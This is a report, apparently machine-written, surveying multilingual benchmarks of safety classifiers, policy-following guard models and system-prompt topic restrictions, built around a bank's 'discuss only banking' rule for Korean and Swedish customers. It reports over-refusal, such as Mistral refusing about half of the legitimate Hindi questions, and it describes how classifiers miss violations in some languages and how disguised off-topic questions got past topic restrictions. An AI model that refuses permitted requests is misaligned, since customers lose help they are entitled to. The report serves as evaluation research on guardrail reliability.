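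Classifier accuracy varies more between languages when messages are subtler. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested classifiers on implied hate and on harmless messages that resembled it, in eleven languages. It measured AUC, which is how often a classifier rates a randomly chosen hateful message as more dangerous than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. PolyGuard ranged from 0.54 in its worst language to 0.87 in its best, and the largest Qwen3Guard in the study ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. In some languages, classifiers that handle open insults well can barely detect implied ones. Customers who want investment advice may well ask indirectly too, even though they have no reason to hide what they want.

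Commercial comparisons give buyers little information about how accurate safety classifiers are in languages other than English. Artificial Analysis tested classifiers on 7,232 prompts, but all three of its datasets are in English, and it does not list other languages among its themes for future tests.

### Polish as the nearest evidence for Swedish

Polish has far less text available than English but far more than Yoruba, and like Swedish it uses the Latin alphabet with extra letters. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues built a Polish test from requests and chatbot replies, with 50 examples of each of Llama Guard's 14 harm types and 200 harmless examples. Unlike PolyGuard's test, it uses text that language models wrote in Polish. They also made a version with typing errors, missing accents and scanning mistakes.

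These figures are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for spotting unsafe texts and the F1 for spotting safe ones, so they are not comparable with the figures above. HerBERT is a small language model trained only on Polish text.

| Classifier | Polish | Polish with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.0 | 75.3 |
| PolyGuard | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 with added Polish training | 93.8 | 81.4 |
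| HerBERT trained on 6,487 hand-checked Polish examples | 92.7 | 91.3 |

Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Polish, yet it scored higher on the original Polish texts than on their English translation, where it got 78.6. That comparison somewhat favours the Polish result, because Llama Guard had proposed the labels for the Polish texts before people corrected them, and nobody checked the English translation by hand. In a fairer comparison, using English chatbot replies that the researchers translated into Polish, Llama Guard 3 did almost equally well in both languages, scoring 78.9 in English and 78.4 in Polish.

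With spelling errors in the text, Llama Guard 3 lost nine points, PolyGuard lost four and HerBERT lost just over one. A Swedish customer who types *rad* for *råd* makes the same kind of error, so a test with perfect spelling may overstate how well a classifier would do in a real chat.

HerBERT's result shows that a small local model with a few thousand good examples can match a much larger multilingual one. The multilingual model is still useful for covering several languages. After further training on translated Polish data, HerBERT scored 93.5 in Polish but only 63.8 in English, and a filter that called everything unsafe would have scored about 44. A bank that used a similar Swedish model would need another classifier for customers who write in English.

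### Classifiers built for Korean or the Nordic languages

The Korean company Kakao has released a Korean safety classifier, Kanana Safeguard, but none of the comparisons above includes it. HerBERT rivals PolyGuard in Polish, but it is unclear whether a Korean-built classifier beats PolyGuard or Qwen3Guard in Korean. Existing classifiers leave some room for improvement. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean test that combines images with text, found that they let through a sizeable share of unsafe inputs, both for dangers specific to Korean culture and for general ones.

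No published scores appear to compare a Swedish or other Nordic safety classifier for chatbots with the general models. The most direct comparison of Swedish with English is older and covers only toxicity. In *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022), researchers ran an online toxicity scorer on sentences completed by a Swedish language model and on their English translations. The verdicts matched for 97% of the sentences. Of the 104 that differed, 92 had been translated correctly, and a closer look suggested that the scorer was more lenient in Swedish. For example, it marked "the women worked as slaves" as toxic in English but not in Swedish. The 97% does not show how many toxic Swedish sentences the scorer missed, because the verdicts would mostly match anyway if nearly all the sentences were harmless.

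### Low-resource languages

Kumar and colleagues left low-resource languages such as Ewe out of PolyGuard because they lacked models good enough to extend their method to them. A shortage of text in a language weakens both a classifier's underlying language model and the translation software that could supply the classifier with training examples.

Results can vary widely between languages within a single multilingual system. In *X-Guard* (2025), the F1 score for naming the type of harm was 63 in Korean, 30 in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, and 21 in Bambara, which is spoken in Mali. These scores look worse than the Korean ones above because naming the type of harm is harder than telling safe from unsafe. But the task was the same in all three languages, and the Bambara score was a third of the Korean one.

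*SEA-Guard* (2026) tested classifiers on chatbot replies in English and seven languages used in Southeast Asia. Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, had an F1 of 47.8 in English and 29.2 in Burmese. Its AUC in Burmese was 0.48, about the same as guessing. A large gap is not inevitable, since a classifier the researchers trained for the region had an F1 of 79.6 in English and 77.0 in Burmese. But that classifier wrongly flagged 24% of harmless replies on average, compared with 10% for Model Armor, so a bank using it to screen its assistant's answers could withhold many that broke no rule.

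## Can a classifier apply an English policy to text in another language?

To enforce "discuss only banking", the bank needs a classifier that can apply a written policy. Such classifiers can usually apply an English policy to text in another language, but they make more mistakes than they do on English text. In African languages, most models did even worse when researchers also translated the policy into those languages. The results for Korean are better but less direct, and no published test appears to cover Swedish.

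### How the classifier uses the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released two classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and gpt-oss-safeguard-120B. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company made them by further training its general open models, gpt-oss, to label content under a policy supplied with each request.

The bank's software would send the classifier the policy and the customer's message. The classifier writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The bank can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier. Because the underlying model is multilingual, it may connect a Korean question about Samsung shares with the English words "investment advice".

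In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) used the classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20B to stop programmers from pasting passwords and company secrets into a coding assistant. Their 106-line policy contains an instruction to treat the message only as material to judge, a list of eight kinds of sensitive content, criteria for blocking or allowing a message, and 12 worked examples. With this policy, the classifier stopped 96.5% of the messages it should have stopped, compared with 60.1% when it had only a one-line instruction.

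A long policy is hard to apply in any language. OpenAI gave its classifiers several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of messages and the smaller on 43.6%. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that apply supplied policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B scored 23.6% when it received a whole policy and 52.4% when it received one rule at a time. The bank's two-part rule should be easier to apply, but a mistake on a Korean message may still come from difficulty applying the rule rather than from the language.

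A classifier can also appear to follow a policy while judging by a general sense of what is harmful. *LPG* (2026) tested this on DynaGuard, another classifier that accepts the operator's own rules. The researchers took cases that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and ran the classifier again. Every verdict should have changed to safe, but only 36% of DynaGuard's did. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, changed 64% of its verdicts, and 82% when it could reason first. If the bank decided to allow a topic it had previously banned, DynaGuard might keep blocking it.

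OpenAI's language test used exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages, not including Swedish. At the highest reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B answered 82.8% correctly in Korean, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that these scores do not directly measure classification under a policy, so they are little evidence of whether the model can apply an English policy to text in another language.

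### UbuntuGuard's test in ten African languages

UbuntuGuard, the benchmark by Abdullahi and colleagues, does measure whether a classifier can apply an English policy to text in another language. The researchers began with English questions from a Google-led project in which 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, bankers and religious leaders, wrote questions that a chatbot might answer badly. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the subject and the country. Two other language models then wrote a pair of short conversations, one in which the chatbot followed the policy and one in which it broke at least one rule. Google Translate translated the policies and conversations into the benchmark's African languages.

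Under one policy, the chatbot must not present being a pastor as a way to get rich quickly when Nigerians ask about becoming one. In the sample conversation, it breaks the policy by telling a woman that starting her own ministry "can be a lucrative venture if done correctly". Nothing in that reply is dangerous, so a fixed-category classifier would be unlikely to flag it. The bank's rule is similar, because a tip about a share fund is harmless by most general standards.

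The researchers tested eight safety classifiers, three of them policy-reading, and seven general models. The table gives F1 scores for eight of the 15.

| Model | Policy and conversation in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
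| gpt-oss-120B (general) | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| CultureGuard (fixed-category) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed-category) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The three policy-reading classifiers and seven general models all lost 11 to 29 points when the conversation was in an African language and the policy stayed in English. So an English policy still works in these languages, but less well.

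Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that large general models consistently beat specialised classifiers. Their scores don't quite support this, since one specialised classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, came second among all 15 models in both African-language conditions.

The F1 scores again don't distinguish between different kinds of mistakes. CultureGuard missed fewer violations in African languages than in English, yet its F1 fell by 17 points or more, so it must have wrongly flagged many more harmless conversations. Its scores in those languages were little better than the 67 or so that a filter would get by flagging every conversation, given that about half of the conversations break their policy.

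### Why translating the policy made things worse

Of the 15 models, 11 did better with the English policy than with the translated one. Five are fixed-category classifiers, which were not trained to use a supplied policy. Of the other ten, eight did better with the English policy. The exceptions were DynaGuard, which scored almost eight points higher with the translated policy, and a small general model from Alibaba's Qwen family. If DynaGuard relies little on the policy text, a poor translation would lower its score only slightly, but that doesn't explain why its score rose.

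Poor translation probably accounts for some of the loss. The translated conversations averaged above 92 out of 100 on an automatic quality score in all ten languages, but the translated policies averaged only 54 in Yoruba and 43 in Igbo. The researchers discarded the worst translations before testing the models, but some errors must have remained.

Translation quality can't be the whole explanation. The Swahili policies averaged 93 for quality, yet the error rate in Swahili rose from 19% with the English policy to 24% with the Swahili one. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models also received the same translations, but the larger lost 30 points while the smaller lost seven.

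The models also seem to understand some of these languages poorly. With the policy in English, they misjudged 41% of conversations in Ewe, about twice the rate in Swahili. The Ewe and Swahili translations had almost identical quality scores, so the models probably made more errors in Ewe because they understand it less well. However, the evidence is weaker because no Ewe speaker checked the translations. The researchers had reviewers only for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo.

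A classifier's weak grasp of a language would cause more errors if the policy were also written in that language, because misreading a condition in a rule can reverse the verdict, while misreading a sentence in a conversation may not affect it.

A model that is good at a language can still be poor at applying a policy written in it. On OpenAI's exam questions in Yoruba, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B scored 60% and the 20B model scored 53%. But when the policies were translated into Yoruba, the 120B model had an F1 of 52, compared with 78 for the 20B model. An F1 of 52 means it caught only about 35 to 54% of violations, unless most of its flags were false alarms.

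Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training tied the larger model too closely to English patterns. That can explain only part of the drop, because the general gpt-oss-120B, which lacks this extra training, also lost 16 points when the policy was translated. Answers in an unusable format could also have lowered both scores.

The test sets also differ: the English set has 2,449 items from all the countries, while the African-language sets have 2,307 in total and contain only items that survived the translation check. This makes gpt-oss-safeguard-20B's drop from 97 to 85 less certain than its further drop to 78, since the 85 and 78 both come from the African-language items. But a different mix of subjects is unlikely to explain much of the first drop, because the average error rate in English varied only from 5.3% for education to 6.5% for politics.

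These results favour keeping the policy in English for a bank whose customers write in Ewe or Yoruba. They would not justify the same choice for customers who write in Korean, which the models handle much better.

### One policy in English and Farsi

Changing the policy language still affected some classifiers in Farsi, which has much more text available than Ewe. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, the study of questions from asylum seekers, translating the policy often changed Glider's scores but hardly ever changed FlowJudge's.

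FlowJudge's scores had little room to rise, because its averages were between 4.2 and 5.0 on a scale that ends at 5. A reply's score would usually have had to fall to 3 or below to show the two-point change the researchers were counting. Glider's averages were between 1.3 and 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, so its scores had room to rise or fall.

One of the two authors, who is fluent in Farsi, also scored the replies by hand. The table compares those scores with FlowJudge's for two of the three chat models.

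| Replies scored | Human | FlowJudge, English policy | FlowJudge, Farsi policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o, in Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 4.63 |
| Mistral Small, in English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.86 |
| Mistral Small, in Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The human scorer found the Farsi replies worse than the English ones, but FlowJudge, using the English policy, rated the Farsi replies better. It therefore missed a drop in quality that a Farsi reader noticed, which supports the view that its steadiness comes from leniency. However, the comparison relies on one person's judgement, and another reader might have scored differently.

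The Farsi policy made Glider stricter. Its average score fell in five of the six combinations of chat model and language, and usually moved further from the human scores. GPT-5-nano, the general model that gave yes-or-no verdicts, became more lenient overall. It found violations in 29 of 180 replies under the English policy and 20 under the Farsi one, while the human scorer found seven.

A bank therefore couldn't assume that translating its policy would always make its filter stricter or looser. The size of the effect is also less certain for Glider, which Pakzad and Nissani ran once, than for GPT-5-nano, which they ran three times.

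### Evidence from Korean

Park and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B is the closest match to the bank's usual setup, which applies an English policy to Korean messages. Of their 2,000 invented prompts, 60% were in English, 34% in Korean and 3% each in Japanese and Chinese. The policy was in English, with some worked examples in Korean and Japanese. In the final test, the classifier stopped 355 of 368 sensitive prompts and wrongly stopped 17 of 559 harmless ones.

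Park and colleagues don't report Korean results separately, but their totals limit how bad those results could be. Assuming 34% of the sensitive prompts were in Korean, the classifier caught at least about 90% of them, because it missed only 13 sensitive prompts across all languages. On the same assumption, it wrongly stopped at most 9% of the harmless Korean prompts. Korean recall could still be several points below English recall. We can infer almost nothing about Chinese from the totals, because the classifier could have missed nearly every sensitive Chinese prompt without changing the overall result much.

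The researchers had to adapt the policy for Korean. Their most useful edit was a rule to block messages containing Korean confidentiality labels, such as *daeoebi*, "confidential". The bank could likewise add a line explaining that *multagi* means buying more of a falling stock. But rules like this can have the same problems as a word list. Three of the 17 false alarms involved Korean words that sound like a confidentiality label but mean something else.

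Writing the policy in Korean can also work, at least for a classifier trained to use Korean policies. Zhao and colleagues built BabelSafe, a test whose rules come from AI laws and guidelines in their original languages, including South Korea's AI Basic Act. They also trained BabelGuard-7B, a classifier that takes a policy as input. Its F1 scores in Korean and English were 95 and 96 for direct requests, 91 and 92 for disguised requests, and 63 and 66 for chatbot replies.

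The Korean and English cases come from different laws, so they are not matched. BabelGuard had also trained on requests written for most of the same rules. To check whether it used the policy text, the researchers kept a tenth of the rules out of its early training. Supplying one of these rules with the message raised BabelGuard's average F1 across all the languages from 61 to 75, so it was not relying only on what it had memorised.

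gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had no such preparation for the same test. Across 13 language settings, it caught 94% of the direct requests that broke a rule but wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones. For chatbot replies, it raised almost no false alarms but caught only 44% of violations. Zhao and colleagues don't give its Korean scores, and its English results may be just as uneven.

Other new classifiers can read policies and handle Korean, but their developers have tested the two abilities separately. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia classifier trained in 12 languages, including Korean. Its training data also includes conversations about staying on topic in finance and other fields, which is close to what the bank needs. It scored an F1 of 84 on custom finance policies. On PolyGuard's translated requests, which use standard harm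 categories, it scored 79 in Korean and 85 in English. Neither test measured how well it would apply the bank's policy to a customer's question in Korean.

*SingGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that adapts to the operator's policy, but its multilingual scores come from PolyGuard and RTP-LX, which test standard harms. The scores therefore don't show whether the classifier can apply an operator's English policy to text in another language. The paper notes that models often fail outside English by flagging too few unsafe requests. On RTP-LX, for example, 97% of the prompts GPT-5.1 flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 45% of the toxic prompts.

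The Korean business assistant studied by Han and colleagues applies written policies, though it is not a safety classifier. Its average accuracy was nearly the same in Korean and English, but the Korean and English versions led to different actions in 6.1% of individual cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since restarting the model changed 3% of its decisions in a separate test on other cases.

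Letting the model reason affected its accuracy much more than the language did. On unfamiliar policies, it chose the right action in 70.7% of cases when it had to answer at once and 88.0% when it could reason first. But in the researchers' speed test, a typical decision took about nine seconds with reasoning and less than a tenth of a second without it.

OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. For its internal version, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to check. If the bank did the same, the fast classifier would also need to work well in Korean, because any question about *multagi* that it missed would never reach the classifier that reads the policy.

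### Evidence that bears on Swedish

The most useful result for Swedish comes from a different task, labelling passages from privacy policies. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) used the general model gpt-oss-120B to do this in the 24 official languages of the European Union, which include Swedish. Macro F1 ranged from 90.4 to 92.7 across the languages, so Swedish is at most 2.3 points behind the best.

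On UbuntuGuard, the same model lost 14 points when the conversation changed from English to an African language, even though the policy stayed in English. The much smaller spread across European languages suggests that performance in Swedish would be closer to performance in English than in Ewe. But privacy policies are formal documents, and labelling a passage's topic is easier than deciding whether a casual question asks for investment advice.

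Results in Dutch, a Germanic language like Swedish, are also somewhat encouraging. On BabelSafe, BabelGuard-7B scored 97 in Dutch for direct requests, 89 for disguised requests and 65 for chatbot replies, all within three points of its English scores. But the classifier had trained on Dutch examples, and BabelSafe has no Swedish examples.

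## Do system prompt restrictions hold in other languages?

The bank could put its rule in the assistant's system prompt instead of adding a separate classifier. For its foreign customers, it could keep the prompt in English or translate it into Korean and Swedish. In tests, models from 2024 and earlier followed simple translated rules about as well in Swedish as in English, and somewhat less well in Korean. In a test of topic restrictions with Chinese and Hindi questions, some models kept to their topic as well as they did in English, while others answered almost half of the questions they should have refused. No published test of topic restrictions appears to cover Korean or Swedish users.

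### How code checks whether a model followed a rule

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks based on IFEval, a set of 541 English prompts. Each prompt combines a task with one or more rules that a short program can check. For example, the task might be to write a story, and the rule might be to use the word "sneaker" at least ten times. The program counts the word and returns a pass or a fail, whatever the quality of the story.

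*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts IFEval to 30 languages, including Korean but not Swedish. GPT-4o followed 84% of the individual rules, but it followed all the rules in a prompt only 71% of the time. The second figure is closer to the bank's situation, because a system prompt usually contains many rules that the assistant has to follow at once.

Some of the checks make no sense in Korean. For example, a model can't follow a rule to write only in capitals, because the Korean script has no capital letters. Python is a common language for such checks, and its built-in test for capitals returns "false" for any Korean sentence, so the model fails whatever it writes. If the program instead converts the reply to capitals and looks for a difference, the model always passes. For *KITE*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) had five native speakers review a Korean translation of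 IFEval and kept only the prompts that all five accepted, which removed 114 of the 541.

A word count does run on Korean text, but it measures something different because the program usually counts the pieces of text between spaces. "I'd like to open an account" has six, and its Korean equivalent, 계좌를 열고 싶어요, has three. A 50-word limit is therefore much looser in Korean than in English, and a 50-word minimum is much stricter. Researchers have to set new limits or count something else, such as syllables. Keyword counts run into the same problem with Korean particles as word lists do.

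In *MAXIFE*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a test in 23 languages, including Korean and Swedish. They adapted their checks to Bengali digits and the wide punctuation marks of Chinese and Japanese. For rules about style and tone, which code can't check, they used an LLM judge. Its scores matched human scores in about 95 to 97% of sampled cases.

Without this work, errors in a benchmark can be counted as the model's errors. Zeng and colleagues tested models in five languages, using both a machine-translated test and one they had also adapted to the local culture. Scores on the two versions differed little in Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, models followed every rule in 22.1% of the adapted prompts and 19.8% of the machine-translated ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score differed by about 7 points. The paper's abstract says machine translation lowers scores by 7 to 22%, which is more than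 most of these figures suggest.

### Translated rules in Korean and Swedish

These benchmarks translate the rule and the task together, so they test something closer to a translated system prompt than an English one. On Marco-Bench-MIF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90 in English and 82 in Korean, and GPT-4o scored 88 and 79. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest English score of all the models, 90.5, but scored only 62.5 in Korean, so choosing a model by its English score could mean picking one of the worse options for Korean. All three did much worse in Yoruba, where Claude scored 62, GPT-4o 59 and Llama 37.5.

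MAXIFE provides the Swedish figures. The table shows average scores, which include partial credit for rules that a model followed in part.

| Model | English | Swedish | Korean | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.2 | 89.6 | 78.9 | 75.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 | 87.6 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.9 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.1 | 77.7 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.6 | 69.4 | 60.7 | 30.1 |
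| Average | 79.7 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 61.4 |

Swedish has the highest average of all 23 languages. Malay, at 77.3, is also close to English. Liu and colleagues can't explain why three of the five models did better in Swedish than in English. The checks may be partly responsible. For instance, a maximum word count is slightly easier to meet in Swedish because a compound counts as one word. So the result is good evidence against a large drop, but it doesn't show that models obey Swedish rules better.

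On both benchmarks, most of the leading models score about 7 to 10 points lower in Korean than in English. Newer models probably score higher in every language, but that wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

A translated benchmark also leaves out rules that exist only in Korean. KITE added 100 of these, such as switching a sentence from polite to casual speech or replacing one of Korea's two sets of number words with the other. GPT-4o averaged 90 on the translated rules and 64 on the Korean ones. HyperCLOVA X, a model built for Korean, averaged 64 and 48 respectively. The Korean tasks may simply be harder, since they include writing without grammatical particles. But a bank in Seoul would want its assistant to use polite speech, and a good score on translated English rules doesn't show that it can. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues) likewise combines general rules with language-specific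 ones for French, Japanese and Spanish.

All of these tests have two weaknesses as evidence about system prompts. The rule usually comes from the user, in the same message as the task, so the user isn't asking for something the rule forbids. The rules also concern the form of an answer more than its subject. A model that can keep a Korean reply under 50 words may still recommend a fund to a customer who asks for one, even if the system prompt forbids it.

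### Choosing between an English prompt and a translated one

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the question and the rules in English while asking for a reply in another language. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 32 to 53 in low-resource languages and from 59 to 67 in the middle group, which includes Korean. It hardly changed in high-resource languages, including Swedish. The researchers ran the full test only on this model and Gemini 1.5 Flash, because the method had seemed to work relatively well on them in small trials, so the method may help stronger models less. The bank's customers would also write their questions in their own language, not in English as in this test.

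Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the bank's two options more directly in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*. They built 1,000 system prompts by randomly combining short components, such as a role or an instruction to reason step by step. Three small open models answered questions on academic subjects, mathematics and moral dilemmas in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The system prompt was either in English or in the language of the question.

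The English prompts led to slightly lower accuracy, larger differences between languages and fewer questions answered the same way in every language. Zhang and colleagues call the loss marginal and point out that a single English prompt is easier to maintain. But in the African languages of UbuntuGuard, translating the policy usually made classifiers worse. Translation may help a little in languages the model handles well and do harm in those it handles poorly.

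Prompts that gave the model a role, a style or instructions on how to behave tended to lower accuracy, while step-by-step reasoning tended to raise it. Safety reminders made no significant difference. This is a minor concern for the bank, because its prompt would consist largely of a role and instructions on how to behave.

The researchers then searched for one English prompt that would work in all five languages. They trained a small model to predict how well a prompt would score, and used its predictions to keep and vary the best candidates over 25 rounds. The search improved average accuracy, consistency and the two measures of difference between languages by 5 to 10%. So this kind of search can make a single prompt more reliable across languages without translation. However, the search rewarded correct answers to exam-style questions. To get a model to follow "give no investment advice"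 more reliably, the bank would have to reward the right refusals instead.

### Keeping an assistant on topic

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested rules much like "discuss only banking". They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour and included a standard refusal and some examples. Each assistant received 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects that it should refuse. They repeated the test with the questions in Chinese and Hindi. The system prompts appear to have stayed in English, which would match the bank's usual arrangement of an English prompt with questions in another language.

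The table gives percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Off-topic refused: English | Chinese | Hindi | On-topic answered: English | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80 | 85 | 83 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 55 | 55 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94 | 50 | 63 | 74 | 79 | 71 |
| Mistral 24B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 71 | 49 |

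Qwen3's performance barely changed between languages, and gpt-oss-120B did slightly better outside English. Gemma refused 94% of the off-topic questions in English but only half of them in Chinese. Mistral refused nearly every off-topic question in all three languages, but also half of the legitimate ones in Hindi.

The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives a second set of scores for some models, which differ from the first by up to 20 points. Mistral, for example, answered 49% of the legitimate Hindi questions in the first set and 67% in the second. Gemma's refusal rate in Chinese is almost the same in both sets, at 50% and 52%, so its drop looks real.

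Lei and colleagues also had a language model disguise the off-topic questions as ones that suited the assistant. Refusals fell sharply in every language, but less in Hindi than in English. Qwen3 refused 29% of the disguised questions in English and 62% in Hindi. The researchers disguised the questions in English before translating them, and translation may have made the disguises less convincing. The higher refusal rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen3 applied its rules better in Hindi.

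Adding a reminder after each question to follow the system prompt raised Llama's refusal rate for undisguised Chinese questions from 62% to 95%. But the same reminder reduced the share of legitimate Hindi questions that Mistral answered from 67% to 19%. A bank that tested the reminder in one language would need to test it again in the others.

Lei and colleagues tested leading commercial models only in English. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all refused at least 95% of the undisguised off-topic questions, but that doesn't show what they would do in Korean. The test also used exam questions, which are easier to recognise as off topic than a question about shares, which sounds like banking. The closest evidence for Korean is still Han and colleagues' business assistant, which did about as well in Korean as in English. But it was specially trained to apply written policies, whereas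 the bank would rely on a general model and a prompt.

Tests of customer-service agents come closer to real use, because the agent has to follow a company's policy while it changes orders or bookings. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in six languages. Their task completion rate was 14.7 points lower in Korean than in English, but in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi it was within 3.2 points of the English rate. In Korean, the agents also missed more responses and had trouble with tools and names, so the gap doesn't measure rule-following alone.

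*SEATauBench* (2026) offers a way to compare the bank's two options. It tests written conversations in another language, once with the policy in English and once with the policy and the company's data translated too. It covers four Southeast Asian languages and Mandarin. Extending it to Korean or Swedish would require native writers, because machine translation makes such test conversations unnatural, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of a similar test.

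### Answering in the right language

Models often break even simple rules about which language to answer in. On Marco-Bench-MIF, GPT-4o followed such rules 95% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 58%. When asked in Chinese to tell a joke only in Swahili, GPT-4o told it in Chinese.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested whether it matters which language the rule is written in. It took 70 questions in 32 languages and added an instruction such as "Respond in German", written either in English or in the requested language. The score combines how often the model used the right language with how relevant its answers were. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

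| Language of the reply | Instruction in English | Instruction in the reply language |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 42.7 | 66.4 |
| Swedish | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Danish | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| English | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Average of all 32 | 67.7 | 67.3 |

Writing the instruction in Korean helped a lot, while writing it in Swedish made no difference and writing it in Danish, a close relative of Swedish, made results worse. The averages are almost equal, so they don't show these differences. The model almost never switched to English when asked. Its score of 7.1 is close to what it would get by answering in English only when the question was already in English. The instruction came after the question rather than in a system prompt, and the model is small and old, so the pattern may not hold for the bank's assistant.

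In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) put the rule in the system prompt and used larger models. They took 182 conversations and changed the language of the user's last message. When a conversation in English ended with a message in German, Chinese, Spanish or Arabic, five models replied in the new language 88 to 99% of the time. When a conversation in one of those languages ended with a message in English, GPT-5 switched to English in 95% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 74%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 8% and Command R+ in 1%.

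The researchers then told three of the models to "always respond in the language of the user's most recent message". Claude's rate went from 7.7 to 7.1%, Command R+'s from 0.8 to 0.7% and GPT-5's from 95.1 to 94.0%. The rule had almost no effect, although it was clear and following it required no judgement about the topic. A bank customer who starts in Spanish and switches to English might keep getting Spanish answers, even if the system prompt includes this rule.

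Kim and colleagues tried only one wording, and they supplied the earlier replies in each conversation instead of letting the models write them. Another wording or a live conversation might produce a different result. They also didn't test Korean or Swedish.

Other kinds of rules seemed to carry over better in the same experiment. In 69 of the conversations, the model has to remember a rule the user sets at the start, such as a maximum of four words per item. The other 113 test whether it remembers facts about the user. GPT-5 handled 57% of all the conversations correctly when everything was in English and 59% when the last message was in another language. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71% in both cases. The other three models did somewhat worse after the switch, but about as well as when the whole conversation was in the other language. The models could apparently apply an instruction from the English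 part of a conversation to a question in another language, even when they replied in the wrong language.

Newer studies still often find models answering in the wrong language. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), reviewers examined 972 replies and found that 61% used the requested language, 15% used another and nearly 10% mixed languages. Most of the rest contained too little text to identify the language.

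### How rules in one prompt affect each other

Instruction-following benchmarks test only a few rules at a time, but a real system prompt may contain dozens. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into 56 blocks. Removing 34 of them would have broken the agent's tools or security rules. For each of the other 22, Mason wrote a probe, a user message to test whether the model follows the block's rule. A program graded some of the replies, for example by looking for banned emoji, and the model graded others itself.

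Gemini Flash 2.0 translated the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, but the user's messages stayed in English. The experiment is therefore like the case of the bank's foreign resident in Seoul, not the cases of its Korean and Swedish customers.

These are the average scores, where 1 means that the model followed every rule.

| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
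| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

Three models did best with the English prompt, but Mistral did worst with it and best with the Mandarin one. Compliance with individual rules varied much more than the averages. For example, Haiku always followed a rule against using its to-do list while saving code changes when the prompt was in English, but never when it was in Mandarin.

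Some of these changes came from the translation itself. Another rule required the agent to hand complex analysis to a tool called Explore. In the Spanish prompt, the name became *explorar*, an ordinary verb, and Haiku's score fell from 1.00 to 0.22. The Mandarin translation bolded a key word in a different rule, and Haiku's score rose from 0.50 to 1.00. If the bank translated its prompt, it would need to keep product names and formatting unchanged.

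Mason then removed one block at a time and measured how Haiku's average score changed. A negative number means the model followed its rules less well without the block.

| Block removed | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Give no time estimates | −0.140 | +0.078 |
| Create no new files | −0.099 | +0.066 |
| Avoid overengineering | −0.098 | +0.033 |
| Stay objective | −0.054 | +0.102 |

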